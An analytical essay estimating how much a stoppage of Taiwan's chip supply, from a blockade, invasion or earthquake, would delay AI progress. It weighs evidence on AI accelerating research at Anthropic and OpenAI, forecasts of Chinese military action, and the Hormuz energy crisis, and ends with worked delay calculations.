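The strongest reason to expect little delay is that AI could find better methods, use them to become a better researcher, and so speed up its own progress on existing chips. Forecasters call this a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume it won't happen, and their main model can't produce it because the equations don't include research labour, whether human or AI.

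An appendix to the paper also accounts for human labour, using estimates for OpenAI in which labour matters about twice as much as experimental compute. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 90%, to one doubling roughly every six years.

That calculation assumes that the research staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Companies can't hire much faster than that, but AI could add labour much faster. If AI multiplied a lab's research labour tenfold every year, then by the same equation the time horizon would double about once a year even if compute didn't grow.

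But AI systems that do research also need chips. With a fixed stock of chips, a lab can run more of these systems only by making them more efficient. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of the lab's methods doubles its research labour. Under the OpenAI estimates, doubling the labour supports only another 0.64 of a doubling in efficiency, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the speed-up fades. For the speed-up to sustain itself, each doubling in efficiency would have to increase useful research labour about threefold. That might happen if the AI systems became more capable as well as needing less computing power, and whether it will is probably the most important unknown in this dispute. Whitfill has since discussed a newer model of this feedback with Tom Cunningham for METR.

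Some forecasts estimate how much effective compute AGI would need and when labs will have it. Later versions added the effect of AI automating its own research. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, includes this feedback. The biggest changes in the model come when AI can do all of a lab's coding and when AI's judgement about research surpasses that of the best humans.

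A simpler version depends less on those two steps. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately cautious assumptions and still predicts that AI will do over 99% of AI research by late 2032. But it assumes that compute keeps growing at current rates, so it can't show how much automation would happen after a stoppage.

### Faster research at Anthropic

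By late 2026 there was direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. It tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

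Few people had expected this so soon. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave it 8%. Anthropic's reported speed-up is smaller than threefold, but it came three years before 2029.

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with other labs' models included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. That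 analysis would probably have shown how much Anthropic's researchers depend on compute.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR estimated how much help researchers must be getting from AI. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve about three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress without more experimental compute takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra settled on about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated about 12 times.

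Cotra's estimate supports both sides of the argument about chips. It implies that Anthropic gets only twice the progress from ten times the labour, because compute limits the gain. It also implies that growth in training compute now contributes about a quarter of Anthropic's progress, down from half. If training compute stopped growing now, Anthropic would at first still improve its models about 1.5 times as fast as it did in 2025. The pace would then fall as the easier ideas ran out, unless AI's contribution to research kept growing on the same chips.

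These conclusions partly follow from the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. The staff's 12-fold figure provides some independent support, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. In July Thomas Kwa made a more cautious estimate for METR (2026). Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and he argued that this meant individual researchers were more than twice as productive. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because researchers don't only code, and the extra code may be worth less.

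### Did Anthropic also add more chips?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But training runs use only a small part of a lab's research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers suddenly get more done, the company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. After accounting for that extra compute, he attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI.

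Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress about 2.1 times as fast. Quadrupling both labour and compute makes it four times as fast.

Anthropic's growth is consistent with this. Epoch AI attributes the company's fast-rising compute to rapid growth in its revenue and funding. Some of that compute serves customers, so the rise doesn't show how much went to experiments. But Anthropic's stock of chips was certainly growing while its progress sped up.

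AI may still be the reason for the extra compute, since experiments are worth more when AI can plan and run them. Either way, if the supply of new chips stopped, a lab would lose the part of the speed-up that came from extra experiments. Tadepalli concludes that his result supports regulations that restrict research compute.

Greenblatt's own 2026 post for Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, shows how quickly opinion has moved. It considers a claim that one of Anthropic's models was as useful as letting every employee do four hours of work in each hour. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely, and wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he believed it. Cotra's estimate is now more than twice as high.

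### What OpenAI's researchers do with their agents

OpenAI's coding agents can now by themselves complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeed 79% of the time at checking on training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing complex code for running models. People still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

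These agents use a great deal of compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. By November some were using up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $23,000 would rent about 380 of them for a day. The real number is lower because OpenAI's prices include a profit margin, but the agents still take up chips that could otherwise run experiments or serve customers.

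The agents also make more experiments possible. In August, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its available compute had also grown a lot, and it expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits.

A week of data from OpenAI suggests that AI researchers are still short of compute. On 7 August 2026, the company limited its researchers' work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, researchers used 59% fewer GPUs for training experiments on models of that class but 17% more GPUs for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. If AI had reduced the need for compute, more of the freed GPUs would probably have stood idle. The evidence is thin because it covers only one week at one lab, and OpenAI can't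 rule out other explanations.

### Getting more from each experiment

AI could reduce the need for chips if it chose experiments better than people do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether it does on eight AI research problems. Each model tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt could use a single H100 for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

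In a test of how efficiently AI models use experimental compute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.4. The leading models' efficiency on this test has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This result bears directly on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption, because choosing experiments better works like increasing *E*, which only more chips can do in their model. It would also help a lab with a fixed stock of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that a multiplier of two means a researcher can reach the same result in half the time on the same hardware, not that half the hardware would be enough.

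Improvements in research judgement might keep AI progress going without new chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the chance that improving research judgement alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation.

A rough check with Whitfill and colleagues' equations gives a less dramatic answer. For progress to sustain itself on fixed chips, experiment efficiency has to double about as often as effective compute does. Effective compute doubled about every 3.2 months on the trend up to 2025, so doubling experiment efficiency every three months would be just enough. But if progress is now twice as fast, effective compute doubles about every month and a half, and experiment efficiency is rising only half as fast as it needs to. Extra AI labour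 might make up the difference.

TasteVal probably overstates what would happen in a real lab. Its problems give quick, clear scores, which frontier research rarely does. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more. They also found that models were worse than experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Models now reach a good answer with much less compute, but they are improving more slowly at finding answers better than the experts'.

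Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 solutions that the models produced for these problems, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the stronger ones combined known methods. The human experts' solutions were also mostly combinations, and none was wholly new, so the models' lack of invention may matter less than it seems. But if labs ran out of known methods to combine, they would need the kind of invention that neither group showed.

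Some of the saving also comes from using compute for the model's own thinking, which the 40-hour limit doesn't count. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. About $100 of that was for the GPU that ran the experiments, and most of the rest was for AI models to plan, write code and check the work. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, but each attempt cost 53% more.

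On experiments this small, the extra thinking uses more compute than it saves. It could save far more than it uses on an experiment that runs on thousands of chips for a week, since planning a large experiment needn't take much more thought than planning a small one. So far, labs have used their gains to run more research on more chips. In a stoppage, they could use those gains to run fewer, better experiments, which would probably soften the slowdown considerably in the first year or two. But there is no evidence yet from inside the labs of AI research speeding up while compute stays fixed.

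## How likely a stoppage is and whether AI progress changes the odds

A stoppage of a few weeks would barely affect a lab that could keep improving its models for a year on the chips it already has. A war that destroyed TSMC's fabs would be much more serious. Estimates of "the risk to Taiwan" often combine the two, although a short stoppage is far more likely.

### What would stop, and for how long

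China could begin with what analysts usually call a quarantine, in which its coast guard would stop ships heading for Taiwan, present this as customs enforcement, and let most of them continue. TSMC could keep exporting chips, which are light and valuable enough to leave by air, but fuel and bulk chemicals come by sea and would arrive late.

In a blockade, China's navy and air force would stop nearly all traffic, including cargo planes. If the fabs kept their power and materials throughout a three-month blockade, customers would get three months' worth of chips late. Customers would lose much more if the power failed. A fab that had to throw away every unfinished wafer would deliver no advanced chips for 14 to 20 weeks, or 27–38% of a year's output, even if it restarted the next day.

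An invasion could destroy the fabs or scatter the people who run them, and the world would then have to replace Taiwan's output elsewhere. The table gives rough estimates for each kind of event.

| Event | Effect on chip output | Likely length |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine of shipping | Small, unless fuel or chemicals run short | Weeks to months |
| Blockade | Exports stop, and output too if power fails | The blockade itself, plus up to several months |
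| Invasion | Most output stops | Years |
| Earthquake | Some fabs stop and scrap wafers | Days to weeks |
| Fuel shortage elsewhere in the world | Little, because fabs can pay more than other users | Months, with fabs still running |

The fabs could also survive a crisis but serve different customers. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China might blockade Taiwan or seize outlying islands to extract concessions. The United States might then loosen its export controls, or let China use TSMC, as part of a settlement. World output would recover in that case, but American AI companies would get a smaller share of it.

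### What earthquakes have cost

Earthquakes are the only events on this list that have stopped Taiwan's fabs. The worst, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in central Taiwan on 21 September 1999, killed more than 2,400 people. At the science park in Hsinchu, about 110 kilometres from the epicentre, the main problem was the power cut. Most fabs there were close to normal output within about two weeks, a period equal to about 4% of a year's production.

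TSMC recovered much faster from the earthquake of 3 April 2024, the strongest in Taiwan since 1999. Its fabs kept their power, and its extreme ultraviolet machines escaped damage. TSMC reported that more than 70% of its tools were working again within 10 hours and all of them by the end of the third day. It scrapped some wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production that quarter. The loss after insurance was about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million), or 0.1% of the year's revenue. A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost more, about NT$5.3 billion, probably because it was closer to the fabs in Tainan.

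None of these would have delayed AI noticeably. A stronger earthquake close to a cluster of fabs could do far more damage, but TSMC's main sites, in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan, are spread over about 200 kilometres, so one earthquake would probably not disable them all. The chance that an earthquake stops most of Taiwan's output for months is probably well under 1% a year, though this is a guess because 27 years is a short record for rare disasters.

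### The Hormuz crisis

Taiwan faced the test of an energy shortage in 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February. Ships mostly stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, which cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and a third of its helium. Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas, and fabs use helium to cool wafers.

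Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published on 10 April, predicted that the fabs would be fine because they could outbid almost anyone for energy. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price, that cost about $3 billion, which Epoch AI puts at under 3% of TSMC's revenue, though it is slightly more than 3% of the $90 billion in TSMC's accounts. TSMC's operating margin is above 50%, so electricity prices would have to rise roughly 17-fold to wipe out its profit, whereas gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%.

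The companies that buy the chips could afford even more. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a GPU for $40,000 and pays its suppliers, mainly TSMC, about $10,000. If electricity is 3% of that $10,000, doubling the price of electricity adds $300 to the cost of a $40,000 GPU.

The same reasoning applies to helium. By one estimate, chipmakers use 24% of the world's supply. Without helium from the Gulf, the world still had about two-thirds of its usual supply, nearly three times what chipmakers needed. Getting it to them was harder. South Korea's government believed it had enough in reserve to last through June, while the country's memory makers arranged to buy more from the United States.

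The disruption lasted far longer than the two-week ceasefire that the United States and Iran agreed on 8 April. On 22 June, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September* (Liu, 2026) reported that the two countries were still moving towards a deal to reopen the strait. CPC, Taiwan's state oil and gas company, thought Qatari gas could start arriving in early September. In late July the conflict spread to the Red Sea, and Taiwan's government brought forward its winter fuel planning. But domestic supply was stable and consumers had felt little effect, according to *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026).

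The truce was still shaky in the autumn. Silva Santos (2026) reported in *Iran Truce Odds Dip to 84.5% Before US Vote* on 29 October that the odds of no American strike on Iran before the 3 November elections had fallen seven percentage points in a day. Oil was trading at about $110 a barrel.

Taiwan went roughly half a year without its usual gas from Qatar, and TSMC's fabs kept running. In 2026, TSMC complained about late machines, not power. Events so far have matched Epoch AI's prediction well.

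The same result is unlikely in a blockade. TSMC could outbid other buyers for gas in 2026 because someone was still willing and able to deliver it to Taiwan. *Qatar's LNG supply chain beyond Strait of Hormuz* (Gulf Times, 2026) notes that a country can own vast gas reserves and still be unable to deliver a shipment. Similarly, a blockaded buyer can be unable to receive one, however much it can pay.

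Taiwan stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. If its gas-fired power plants stopped, TSMC would need about 11–13% of the remaining electricity, which the government could provide by cutting power to homes and other businesses. TSMC's power supply would then depend on how long Taiwan's coal lasted, because coal is imported too. The fabs' local suppliers would also need power.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also suggests that a blockade of Taiwan might not end quickly. Iran's navy is far weaker than America's, yet the strait had not properly reopened after nearly four months.

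### What forecasters expect

The best-known forecasts date from late 2025 and vary widely. When *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* was published, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post's author thought 22% was a bit high and had bet against it.

In November 2025, the Metaculus question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) stood at 10% for "2028", less than half of Manifold's 22%. Both forecasts cover the same period, because Metaculus counts "2028" as before 1 January 2028. The page's 0.4% for "2026" covered only the last few weeks of 2025 and should not be read as a forecast for 2026.

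Both forecasts need updating because a year has passed without an invasion or a blockade. The last column below removes the risk for that year, assuming each forecast's risk was spread evenly up to its first deadline.

| Site | Date | Forecasters | Event | Forecast then | Adjusted to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Late 2025 | Not given | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% | 12% |
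| Manifold | Late 2025 | Not given | Invasion before 2030 | 37% | 30% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | 886 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 10% | 5% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | 90 | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | 32% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | 90 | Full-scale blockade before 2035 | 70% | 66% |

The adjustment is only arithmetic and leaves out what forecasters have learned since. The forecaster counts also make the estimates look more reliable than they are. The invasion question has been open since 2022, and many of its 886 forecasters may not have looked at it for years. The blockade figures come from about a tenth as many people, although a blockade is the event that matters most here.

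Short-term forecasts were much lower. The consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page was 1% for an invasion, blockade or attack on the main island between late November 2025 and late May 2026. If the risk were spread evenly over time, Metaculus's 40% for a blockade would imply about 6% for the same six months. The two forecasts are consistent only if nearly all the risk comes later. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* cites a 2% chance of an invasion by 30 June 2026 from Polymarket, a real-money market. Improve the News' *Metaculus* cites a 10% forecast for an attack or blockade in 2026.

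Experts have long thought that a limited use of force is more likely than an invasion. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts made between 2013 and 2023. A significant share of experts expected China to use some kind of force against Taiwan within ten years, though forecasters rated the overall risk of war as low.

A 10–30% chance of a full blockade or an invasion before 2030 seems reasonable, or about 3–11% a year. The top of the range is close to the adjusted Metaculus figure. The bottom gives more weight to the short-term forecasts and to what American intelligence agencies have since published. Not every blockade would last long enough to slow AI, so a stoppage that does is less likely than a blockade or invasion.

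### What China is preparing for in 2027

Many warnings about Taiwan mention 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the commander of American forces in the region, told a Senate committee that the threat would become clear "in the next six years". According to Mickle, he was the first senior officer to tell Congress that Xi wanted his army to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027. William Burns, then the director of the CIA, later said much the same, but added that an order to be ready was not a decision to invade.

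People often left out the second half of that remark. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, was more explicit in its annual threat assessment in March, writing that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. It also said Chinese officials know a landing would be extremely difficult and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) notes that this contradicts a widespread interpretation of Burns's remark.

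The ODNI assessment does not contradict the Pentagon, which said in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. The Taipei Times (2026) compared the two statements and noted that President Trump had played down the risk of an attack during his term. The Washington Times (2026) accused the intelligence agencies of minimising the threat. Politics may have influenced the wording, but the main finding is modest. It describes current plans, which Xi could change, and ODNI explicitly denied only a plan to invade. On other kinds of pressure, it wrote only that China would probably keep pursuing unification without open conflict in 2026.

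The state of China's military leadership is the better reason to expect no invasion soon. Xi has removed many of his top commanders. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, reports that China's top general may have lost his job because he thought an early attack was infeasible and preferred a target of 2035. It also reports that the PLA has not adopted the joint training it needs for either a blockade or an invasion, and that new commanders will need a few years to fix this. The analyst Amanda Hsiao said in March 2026 that the purges had effectively ruled out an invasion for at least two years (quoted in Improve the News).

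The purges could make a war more likely after that. ICDS expects the new commanders to carry out Xi's wishes more eagerly than the old ones, and they may be less willing to tell him that a plan won't work. This would shift some of the risk to AI timelines out of 2027 and into 2029 or later. The purges would do less to rule out a quarantine, which China could run mainly with its coast guard.

### The silicon shield

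People in Taiwan often call the chip industry a "silicon shield", on the theory that China won't attack because it needs Taiwan's chips and that the United States would defend the island for the same reason. Ben Thompson argued in 2020 that TSMC was a significant deterrent for both reasons, since a war would almost certainly destroy some of what each side depended on.

Economic harm doesn't always deter leaders. Mickle reports that American chip executives asked in 2021 why Xi would take Taiwan when doing so would damage China's economy. A few months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the executives to reconsider their assumptions about autocrats. The prospect of economic harm may still affect China's decision. McKinsey and Bloomberg Economics both estimate that losing Taiwan's chips or fighting over the island would reduce China's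 output by a larger percentage than US output.

For AI chips, however, the shield has been getting weaker. Export controls have cut Chinese companies off from TSMC's best chips, so Beijing has less to lose if they disappear. The Arizona fabs will gradually reduce what Washington would lose as well. Thompson complained in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025) that the United States had made China less dependent on Taiwan while becoming more dependent on it.

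### Would an American lead in AI provoke an attack?

Some analysts go further and argue that the shield could become a target. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, make the argument in roughly four steps:

1. The United States leads in AI largely because it can buy Taiwan's chips and China can't.
2. Many American officials believe that whoever builds human-level AI first will gain a decisive advantage, and say so in public.
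3. If China's leaders came to believe it too, and thought they were falling irrevocably behind, they would look for ways to slow American AI.
4. Taking Taiwan would achieve unification and cut off the chips at the same time.

They add that Beijing may think it has limited time to act, because cutting off Taiwan will do less harm to American AI once TSMC can make and package enough chips in Arizona. They did not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

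Thompson reaches a similar conclusion by considering what China gains from waiting. China's military and industrial strength has been growing relative to America's, so each year of waiting has improved its position. Waiting would no longer help if the United States were about to develop AI that gave it a lasting military advantage. In Stratechery in January 2026, he wrote that China's best strategy would then be "taking TSMC off of the board", which it could do with missiles and without an invasion.

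Missiles make the purges less reassuring, because an army that can't yet coordinate a landing can still hit a few large, fixed buildings. But a missile strike would achieve only one of the two aims in the fourth step. China would have destroyed the economy of an island it claims as its own, and risked a war with the United States, without gaining control of it.

An attack might also fail to close the gap in AI. Even if American compute stopped growing and Huawei did as well as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China would not catch up until about the end of 2030. A comment on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* suggests that China could roughly match American compute by cutting off Taiwan. That is possible, but catching up would take years.

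The case for attacking depends on how many more chips American companies need to build the AI that Beijing fears. If they already had enough, destroying TSMC would come too late. If they needed another ten years of growth, China could wait and work on its own chips. Beijing would be most tempted to attack if the breakthrough seemed to need about two more years of chips from Taiwan. On current trends in AI, it could plausibly reach that view in 2027 or 2028, while its commanders are still new to their posts.

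There is little evidence that China's leaders think this way. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick acknowledge that politics will matter most in any decision about Taiwan, and that it is debatable whether Xi believes human-level AI is close. China has concentrated on applying AI in areas such as robotics, and its leaders may consider the American talk exaggerated. ODNI lists the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics and the chance of American intervention among the things Beijing will consider. It doesn't mention AI there, though it warns elsewhere that a conflict could disrupt the supply of chips.

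Forecasters have not reacted as if AI were raising the risk either. On Metaculus, they put the chance of an invasion before 2028 at 20% earlier in 2025 and at 10% that November. If the earlier forecast dates from the start of the year, the shorter time remaining would by itself have lowered it to about 15%. The rest of the drop came during a year of rapid American progress in AI. This is weak evidence, because forecasters were reacting to many other things, and Chinese leaders may take AI more seriously after what American models achieved in 2026.

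Beijing also has less drastic options. It has already restricted exports of rare earth metals in response to American controls, and it could steal models, hack AI companies or sabotage data centres. Attacking Taiwan to slow AI makes sense only if these measures have failed or seem too weak.

### Should China be allowed to buy the chips?

If a chip shortage gives China a reason to attack, selling it chips might remove that reason. Thompson wants the United States to let Chinese companies, including Huawei, order chips from TSMC and buy Nvidia's best products. He would also close loopholes in the controls on chipmaking machines, so that SMIC could not become a good substitute. China would then depend on Taiwan again and would lose more by attacking it.

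Thompson admits that this would "unleash China in terms of AI". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers that reason enough to reject it. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would be a big mistake, "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson replied that when the United States had a nuclear monopoly, for a few years after 1945, it didn't rely on a factory that its rival could easily destroy.

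(Amodei's company competes with Chinese labs for customers and, through its suppliers, for TSMC's wafers. That doesn't make him wrong, but he is not a neutral judge.)

Thompson and Amodei are worried about different dangers, and Thompson's plan makes the one Amodei worries about worse. Making China dependent on TSMC would take more than a few thousand chips. If Chinese companies bought a fifth of the AI chips sold in 2026, they would get about 6.6 million H100 equivalents, which would more than double China's total compute in a year. American companies would lose the same amount, because TSMC has no spare wafers. Thompson could answer that a smaller American lead is partly the aim, since the lead would tempt Beijing to attack.

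His plan is less convincing in assuming that China would let itself become dependent on TSMC. Huawei's managers, having lost access to TSMC once, would probably buy all the TSMC chips they could and keep investing in SMIC, knowing that a future president could cut them off again. Tighter controls on chipmaking machines would remind them of that risk. With large stockpiles of TSMC chips and a growing chip industry of its own, China might not be much more reluctant to attack Taiwan than it is now.

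American policy hasn't tested the idea. Thompson welcomed the move to consider licences for H200 sales, but Huawei still can't buy from TSMC.

### If the risk rises as AI advances

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise worrying less about derailment if AGI is close. This makes sense if the chance of a war is about the same every year, but less so if AI progress can cause the war. The next table uses illustrative numbers to compare a constant risk of 5% a year with one that is normally 3% but rises to 15% in the two years before a major AI milestone, when Beijing can see it coming.

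| Time until the milestone | Chance of a stoppage first, constant risk | Chance of a stoppage first, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14% | 30% |
| 7 years | 30% | 38% |

Reaching very capable AI in three years instead of seven halves the chance that a stoppage comes first if the risk is constant, but reduces it by only about a fifth under the rising risk. People who expect very capable AI by 2029 therefore have less reason to dismiss Taiwan as a problem only for those with longer timelines.

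However, a stoppage provoked by AI progress would usually come late. By then companies would have installed many more chips and would be close to the milestone, so they might still reach it by pooling compute or diverting it from customers. The stoppage would mostly delay whatever came next. A war that began for unrelated reasons could come at any time, and would delay the milestone more if it came several years earlier.

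The rising risk would also change the conditions under which companies built the most capable AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes a scenario in which leaders realise what AI could do after a war has begun. They might attack each other's fabs and data centres and move AI research into secret military projects, which would leave little room for safety research or for agreements between the two countries. Enough sabotage could delay AGI considerably, but such a delay would do little to help researchers who want to slow AI to make it safer.

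The same logic is another argument those researchers could make for a treaty. If an expected American lead makes an attack attractive, a limit that both countries could verify would remove some of the motive as well as slow AI. A limit that applied only to China would add to the motive, at least until American companies could get most of their chips from outside Taiwan.

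## Estimating the delay under different assumptions

The estimates below start from how much compute the world would have when a stoppage ended. The delay is the length of the stoppage minus the time the world would normally have taken to reach that amount from today's stock. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show which assumptions change the delay by years and which by only weeks.

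### A three-year stoppage, step by step

We assume that the world's AI compute normally grows 3.3-fold a year, the average since 2022 according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. We set today's stock to 1.

1. A year ago the stock was 1/3.3, or 0.30, so companies added 0.70 during the year.
2. A stoppage cuts new supply to 10% of that for three years. Companies add 0.07 a year, and the stock reaches 1.21.
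3. At the normal rate, the stock would grow from 1 to 1.21 in ln 1.21 / ln 3.3 years, which is 0.16 years, or about two months.
4. Three years have therefore brought two months of normal growth, so the delay is about 2.8 years.

If 30% of the supply survived, the stock would reach 1.63, the equivalent of five months' normal growth, and the delay would be about 2.6 years.

This assumes that AI improves only as fast as compute grows. If half of normal progress would continue without any added compute, the delays fall by half, to about 1.4 and 1.3 years. The general formula is

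*D* = (1 − *p*) × [*T* − ln(1 + *sT*(1 − 1/*g*)) / ln *g*]

where *D* is the delay, *T* is the length of the stoppage in years, *s* is the share of supply that survives, *g* is normal yearly growth, and *p* is the share of progress that needs no added compute.

Pooling would shorten the delay, but only once. According to figures from Epoch AI, OpenAI would have had roughly 2.5 times as much compute at the end of 2025 if it had taken over all the chips that Google DeepMind and Anthropic used. At the normal growth rate of 3.3 times a year, an increase of that size takes ln 2.5 / ln 3.3 years, or about nine months. If pooling gave the leading lab the same increase, it would cut the 2.8-year delay to about 2.1 years. If half of progress needs no added compute, pooling saves only half as much time, and the delay falls from 1.4 years to about one.

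### Which assumptions matter most

The next table gives the delay in years with the surviving supply fixed at 10% and two other assumptions varied. Each column uses a different value for the share of progress that needs no added compute.

| Length of stoppage | None | 20% | Half | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 years | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 years | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

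The equations of Whitfill and colleagues imply that the time horizon would double once instead of five times over three years on a fixed stock of chips, which is close to the 20% column. The 75% column matches Cotra's figures for Anthropic, but only for the start of a stoppage, before the easier ideas ran out. People who agree about the fabs could therefore still disagree about whether a three-year stoppage would delay AI by nine months or by more than two years.

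The surviving share matters much less. Tripling it from 10% to 30% shortens the delay by only three months, because three years of normal growth would have multiplied the stock by 36. Next to that, a stock of 1.6 is hardly better than one of 1.2. Even if 60% of supply survived, the delay would still be 2.3 years. (The surviving fabs might help more by training staff for new ones, which would shorten the stoppage itself.)

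Normal growth may now be closer to the 2.6-fold increase that Epoch AI found for the latest year. The right rate also depends on what the chips are used for. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports much faster growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents. That capacity depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on raw calculation. The table repeats the three-year calculation for these rates and for a much slower one, again assuming that all progress needs added compute.

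| Normal growth per year | Growth missed in three years | Delay if 10% survives | Delay if 30% survives | Time won back by pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold | 97-fold | 2.9 years | 2.7 years | 7 months |
| 3.3-fold | 36-fold | 2.8 years | 2.6 years | 9 months |
| 2.6-fold | 18-fold | 2.8 years | 2.5 years | 12 months |
| 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold | 2.8 years | 2.4 years | 27 months |

Slower growth in compute hardly changes the delay in years, but it means that each year of delay forgoes a smaller increase. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, the world would miss a 3.4-fold increase, and pooling could replace most of it. For a lab whose compute normally quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, a 2.5-fold gain from pooling equals only eight months of growth.

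### What happens after supply returns

The calculation assumes a very fast recovery. For the stock to grow 3.3-fold again in the fourth year, companies would have to add 2.8 units of compute, four times what they added in the year before the stoppage.

If the industry instead restarted at its old output and grew 3.3-fold a year from there, the delay would keep rising after the stoppage ended. It would reach about 3.5 years by the end of the fourth year and eventually nearly four, or two if half of progress needs no added compute. The lack of a recovery year therefore affects the delay more than whether 10% or 30% of supply survived.

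Unusually fast building could recover some of this time. If the stock grew fivefold every year after the stoppage, AI companies would gain about four months on the old trend each year. They would need eight years of such growth to make up a delay of 2.8 years.

Supply has grown that fast before. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of compute were growing about sixfold a year in 2023. But the industry was starting from a small base. In his April 2025 compute forecast for *AI 2027*, Romeo Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm production lines in 2023. Nvidia could therefore grow quickly by taking a larger share of existing fabs, whereas after a long stoppage the industry would have to build fabs first.

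### The expected delay

A forecaster can get a single number by multiplying the delay from a stoppage by the chance of one. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a three-year stoppage begins, during which 10% of supply survives. The table shows the average delay to a milestone, such as AI that can do all of a lab's coding.

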